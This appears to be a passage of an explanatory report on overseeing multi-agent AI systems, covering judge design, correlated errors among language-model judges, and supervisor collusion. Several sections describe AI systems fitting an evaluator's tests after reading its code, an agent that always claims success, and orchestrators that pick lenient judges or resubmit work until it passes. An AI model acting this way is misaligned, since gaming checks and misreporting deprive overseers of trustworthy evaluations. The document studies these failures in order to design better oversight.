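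The other experiment addresses more directly who should control the judging. Ai and colleagues tested three systems on the signal-processing task with and without access to the evaluator's code, which included its fixed test cases. Reading the code raised the average score by 0.093 on those test cases but by only 0.009 on new kinds of signal, where two of the three systems did slightly worse. So most of the apparent improvement came from fitting the tests.

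Hiding the tests also hurt performance on new examples of the same kinds of signal, where the systems that had read the code still scored 0.052 higher, based on averages calculated from the published scores. They had evidently learned something useful about the task. A developer who expects only familiar inputs might reasonably show the workers more.

An orchestrator that both instructs and judges could easily include what it will check in its instructions. That isn't always bad. Rajasekaran's generator, for example, had its acceptance criteria in advance. EvoTrias offers a sensible compromise by letting the agent read the objective, the constraints and the meaning of each measure, but not the evaluator's code. It blocks attempts to open the evaluator's files, as well as forbidding them in the prompt.

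The advertised saving of 64% is relative to CORAL with four top-level agents, a system whose agents both direct the search and write the programs. Across seven mathematics tasks, a full EvoTrias run cost $41.37 on average, compared with $115.10 for this version of CORAL. The single-agent version of CORAL cost 3.9 times less than the four-agent one, or about $30, so it was cheaper than EvoTrias, though its programs scored lower.

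### A judge that checks the outcome

When a subagent reports that it has fixed a page or improved a product, a judge that reads only the transcript has to decide whether to believe it. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, tested what happens when a judge can check the outcome directly. An agent edited a website over six rounds to get more people to sign up. After each round, a simulator calculated how many of a fixed group of imaginary users would sign up. The researchers blocked every network route to the simulator so that the agent could not access it.

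Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep an agent's change, with three runs of each. The first accepted the agent's own claim of improvement. In the second, a stronger model, prompted to reject by default, read the full files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third accepted a change only if simulated sign-ups rose. The counts below are calculated from their reported rates.

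| Basis for accepting a change | Changes accepted, of 18 | Harmful changes accepted, of 10 | Improvements rejected, of 8 | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 18 | 10 | 0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's verdict | 9 | 4 | 3 | 86.7 |
| Simulated sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 0 | 113.0 |

All three methods improved on the site's starting figure of 33.3 sign-ups, mainly because the first changes were obvious. Later changes were harder to judge. The stronger model once approved a new banner and a list of benefits, and sign-ups fell by 23 because the page had become too heavy.

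The zeros in the bottom row are true by definition, since that method accepts only measured improvements, so the middle row is more informative. There, a separate and stronger judge rejected most of the harmful changes but also turned down three of the eight improvements. On another task, where success meant meeting five requirements visible in the files, the same judge accepted no useless changes. It struggled on the first task because it lacked information. The agent's own claims were a poor guide on both tasks because it always claimed success.

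Telling the agent only whether each change had passed, without the sign-up numbers, led to almost the same final result (110.0 against 113.0). With three runs, a small benefit from the numbers could easily have gone unnoticed, but most of the advantage seems to have come from rejecting the right changes.

The simulator makes this a somewhat unfair test of the language-model judge. It calculates sign-ups from a few features, such as page size and the number of steps, and the judge had no access to their weights. Real users might have liked the banner. Sign-ups were also a narrow measure. When the agent removed the email verification step, simulated sign-ups rose and the outcome-based method approved the change, but the judge objected that it would only add unverified accounts. A designer could reasonably require both a better outcome and no serious objection from a judge.

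Park and Choi propose a much larger design than they measured. It has a separately scheduled evaluator that would read databases, version history and web analytics. It also adds records that nobody can overwrite, handovers through files, regular challenges to the agent's assumptions, and a scheduler that restarts dead sessions. They measured none of these four additions separately. Their experiment also had no orchestrator with subagents, only an agent whose own work was under review. Still, an orchestrator that sees only its subagents' final reports has even less evidence than the judge in the middle row, which could read every file.

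### Official guidance on separating agents' duties

Government guidance now recommends separating duties in agent systems, but it has no legal force of its own. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises developers to "codify separation of duties by defining roles, such as 'Orchestrator', 'Reader' and 'Actuator'". CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, and agencies from Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-signed it. The guidance recommends approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and human approval as well for high-stakes ones. It says system designers or operators, not the agents, should decide when a human has to approve. It doesn't list a judge among its example roles or forbid an orchestrator from judging its subagents' work. It suggests having a second agent check new tasks against policy before they run,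 and having redundant agents validate one another's outputs, but doesn't specify whether the second agent should run on a different model.

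## When does a separate judge make the same mistakes?

Suppose a designer moves the judging from GPT-5 to another developer's model. If that model's training data also predates *The Calamity Club*, it may accept 1913 as readily as GPT-5 did. A second judge protects against the first one's errors only to the extent that its own errors are different. The second judge must also be free to report what it finds, which is less certain if the orchestrator picks it or can overrule it.

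The measurements of shared error below come mostly from models that answer questions or judge answers, and the evidence on control comes from economics and a field experiment with human auditors. None of these experiments tests an orchestrator that judges its subagents.

### The arithmetic of two judges

Suppose two judges each miss a share p of the errors, and work passes only if both approve it. If r is the correlation between their misses, then

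share that both miss = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the share of errors both judges would miss by chance, and the second is the extra share they miss because they tend to miss the same things. If each judge misses 20% of errors (p = 0.2), both miss 4% when r = 0 and 12% when r = 0.5. When r = 1, both miss the full 20%, so the second judge catches nothing the first one missed. An independent second judge has an 80% chance of catching an error the first judge missed, but at r = 0.5 that chance falls to 40%.

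In the earlier example with 100 tasks, one judge let through 3.6 of the 18 execution errors. A second judge would cut this to 0.7 if its misses were independent and to 2.2 if r were 0.5. If both judges had only the instructions, a second judge with independent misses would still let through about 9.0 of the 9.5 instruction errors that the first one missed.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

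Engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some safety-critical systems run several separately written programs and take a vote, on the assumption that the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and had to pass 200 random tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their output with a heavily tested reference program's.

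Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if they failed independently. On two of those cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry. To test whether three points lie on a line, a program can measure the angle at one of them, which is 180 degrees if that point is in the middle and zero if it is at an end. More than one student forgot one of those two cases. The shared faults turned up at both universities, so similar teaching can't easily explain them.

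Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described it inaccurately. The original paper warned that voting may give less reliability than the independence calculation predicts, but it did not claim that voting is useless.

Knight and Leveson had also removed ambiguities from the specification beforehand so that it wouldn't cause shared failures. An orchestrator that sends the same faulty instructions to several judges can cause them to fail in the same way.

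### How alike are language models' mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. The random baseline is easy to exceed, since many questions have one tempting wrong answer that would mislead people too.

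After controlling for other factors, models from the same developer agreed on errors 2 to 7 percentage points more often. But models from different developers can also make the same errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, because the judge marked shared mistakes as correct. It lowered the scores of more accurate models, which lost marks when they answered correctly and the judge's own answer was wrong.

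In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), nine judges had to decide without a key whether 39 models had answered 8,707 questions correctly. The researchers measured how alike two models were with

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The chance term depends on the models' accuracy, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes have nothing in common. Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for the models' real accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama was 10 points more accurate on the multiple-choice version. The effect extends beyond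 a judge's own family to any model that makes similar mistakes. This evidence is correlational, and Goel and colleagues had no way to make a model less similar while keeping it equally capable.

Choosing a dissimilar judge seems to help. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that a model checking another's solutions accepted more wrong ones when the two models were more alike, and that strong reasoning models gained most from a checker outside their family. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way to find dissimilar models from their ordinary output. They measured the similarity of 38 models' texts by compressing them in pairs, since texts that share patterns compress better together. On ten unrelated benchmarks, agreement on wrong answers, beyond what chance would produce, averaged 0.167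 for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for the least similar. The link is weak, with a rank correlation of only −0.22 after controls, so the method is a rough guide to choosing a judge.

### Do newer models err more alike?

A separate judge is more likely to make the same mistakes as the model it evaluates when both are more capable. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that their mistakes became more alike as accuracy rose. Kim and colleagues found the same after controlling for developer, architecture and size.

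*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) extended this to recent models acting as judges. The judges had to choose the better answer in each of 400 pairs with known preferences. The last two columns below apply the two-judge formula to the reported accuracies and correlations.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, with the correlation |
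|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 11.6% | 16.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 0.6% | 4.8% |

The three leading models come from three developers, yet they err together about seven times as often as independent judges would (Hossain and colleagues report 7.7 times). Two leading models still let through far fewer errors than two small ones, even though they share a larger proportion of their errors. The leading models are both wrong on about 5% of the pairs they judge, compared with 16% for the small models.

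Hard questions might explain some of the correlation. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult the small models had found each pair, the correlation among leading models barely changed. But small models and Claude Opus 5 may find different pairs hard, so this doesn't rule out the explanation.

It's less clear that a model's being newer matters apart from its being better. *The One-Word Census* (2026) compared models' one-word answers when they were asked to name things such as a language or a dance. Across 58 models from six developers, later releases gave more conventional answers (a correlation of −0.27 between release order and how surprising the answers were). With small models separated from flagships, the correlation shrank to −0.12 and could easily be chance. The prompts also have no right answer, so the results measure conformity rather than error.

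### What a panel can and can't average away

A designer who doesn't trust one judge may average the scores of several. Suppose each judge's score on a ten-point scale has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points, and all the judges overrate confident prose by 1 point. Averaging four judges cuts the random error to 1 point, and averaging a hundred cuts it to 0.2, but the shared 1-point bias remains however many judges there are.

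*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of two to five judges that rated sentiment and toxicity. Adding a second judge always reduced bias more than adding any later judge. Panels that varied other design settings as well as the model did better than panels that varied only the model.

The value of a panel of n judges can be expressed as a number of independent ones:

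effective judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten open-weight judges in Hossain and colleagues' main test had an average correlation of 0.206, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent judges. A panel of any size with that correlation can't be worth more than 4.9 independent judges (1/0.206). These figures describe how much random error remains in an average, not how often a majority vote will be right.

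*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was decent evidence but far from conclusive.

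Kohli's panel scored 72.0%, about the same as its best member's 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. That comparison is a bit unfair to panels, because nobody knows in advance which judge will be best. Some of the shared errors may also be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree.

Mixing very different judges can help, but not reliably. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones, which raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 and its accuracy from 90.0% to 91.5%. But a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3%. On a second dataset, on safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that using judges from different model families doesn't make their errors independent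 if they all get the same prompt.

The two-judge formula can't be extended directly to a large panel, because pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the judges fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found that all 67 models tested failed the same 5.2% of mathematics problems, while a standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% amounts to only 17 problems, and errors in the answer key would produce the same pattern. The models were also solving problems rather than judging solutions. Even so, voting can't select the correct answer if no panel member gave it.

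A panel's agreement can also be mistaken for accuracy. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), judges predicted which version of a product would do better in real trials, and they agreed with one another three to four times more strongly than with the trial results.

### The cost to a judge that was right

Some methods go beyond averaging and move each judge's ratings towards the group's. In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to adjust ten judges' ratings so that they disagreed less. On 100 new prompts, the judges' average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

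Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an unusually accurate judge may get worse. Their simplified account of the adjustment shows why:

new bias = a × own bias + (1 − a) × average bias

Pulling judges toward their average works when their biases point in different directions. If five judges overrate an answer by 2 points and five underrate it by 2, the average bias is zero, and with a = 0.5 every judge's bias halves. Suppose instead that nine judges overrate the answer by 2 points and the tenth scores it correctly. The average bias is then 1.8, so the nine biases fall only to 1.9, while the tenth rises from 0 to 0.9. The total bias stays at 18 points, so the method has only redistributed the error.

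In one variant of the method, Zhang and colleagues removed the information about how closely each answer resembled the judge's own. The judges then agreed with one another even more, but their correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below its starting value.

With an orchestrator and five judges, the judge worth protecting may be the only one that read the original request. If the other four have only the instructions, a majority vote will reject that judge's objection that the user meant a novel. Checking the source whenever a judge raises an objection based on evidence would preserve the objection, but it would also produce more false alarms.

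### When the supervisor gains from silence

Judges can also pass bad work because they have something to gain from it. The economist Jean Tirole analysed this in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, an owner employs a worker and a supervisor. The supervisor sometimes obtains evidence of how easy the worker's job is, and can hide that evidence but can't forge it. When the job is easy, the worker wants the evidence hidden, because the owner would otherwise demand more for the same pay. The worker can therefore offer the supervisor a share of the gain, in money or favours, to hide it.

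Suppose the supervisor's silence is worth 10 to the worker, and the owner pays the supervisor 4 for reporting the evidence. The worker can offer the supervisor 5 to keep quiet, which leaves both better off. To prevent this, the owner has to pay the supervisor at least 10 for the report or reduce what the worker gains from silence. The possibility of such a deal makes supervision more expensive even if nobody ever makes one.

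Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain industrial plants had to have an outside auditor measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own. The researchers and the state regulator randomly selected 233 of 473 plants and, for two years, randomly assigned them auditors who were paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

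Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, while the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. In response, the plants cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The old auditors already worked for separate firms, but this formal separation of duties failed because the plant controlled the auditor's appointment and income. The experiment changed appointment, payment and re-measurement together, so it can't show which mattered most.

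### When the orchestrator controls the judge

A language model earns no fee, but an orchestrator can still have the kind of control that the plants had, for example by choosing the judge. Judges differ a lot in what they can detect. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on criteria about how coding agents used their tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on met and unmet criteria) of 90.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 72.1%. If an orchestrator can pick its judge and was rewarded in training for finished tasks, it could gradually come to favour judges that miss mistakes, even if it has no plan to deceive.

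The two-judge formula shows what happens if the orchestrator can ask a second judge after a rejection and keep whichever verdict it likes. Bad work now passes if either judge misses the error:

share passed = 2p − share that both miss

If approval from either judge is enough and p = 0.2, the error rate is 36% for independent judges and 28% at r = 0.5, both worse than the 20% for a single judge. Requiring both to approve would cut it to 4% and 12%, respectively. Resubmitting unchanged work to one judge until it passes has a similar effect to accepting either judge's approval if that judge's verdicts vary.

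An orchestrator's influence is harder to notice when it comes through the judge's prompt. The orchestrator could pass on its own misreading of the request or mention that it considers the work good. In the hiring experiment described earlier, colleagues became biased once they knew whom the manager had chosen. The judge's verdict is also only advisory if the orchestrator can overrule it.

For a judge model, training is the closest equivalent to payment. If a developer trained the judge on a reward that rose whenever the whole system finished a task, training would reinforce lenient verdicts, much as Park's subagents learned to get their monitor's approval. The judge and the orchestrator would then share an incentive toward approval, even if they never communicated. This is a prediction based on how training works, and no study seems to have measured the effect in a judge that an orchestrator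 selects or prompts.

The Gujarat rules apply fairly directly to multi-agent systems. The operator, not the orchestrator, would choose the judge and write its prompt before the run, and ordinary code would enforce the verdict. A person or a mechanical check would then re-examine a random sample of the work, including work the judge had accepted.

Those re-examinations would also show how much a second judge adds. Hossain and colleagues recommend estimating shared errors from a small set of trusted examples, about 100 in their tests. Suppose two judges review the same 100 pieces of work, all known to be bad, and each misses 20. Four shared misses would suggest that their errors are independent. Twelve would put r at 0.5, and the operator might do better to spend the money on giving one judge more evidence.
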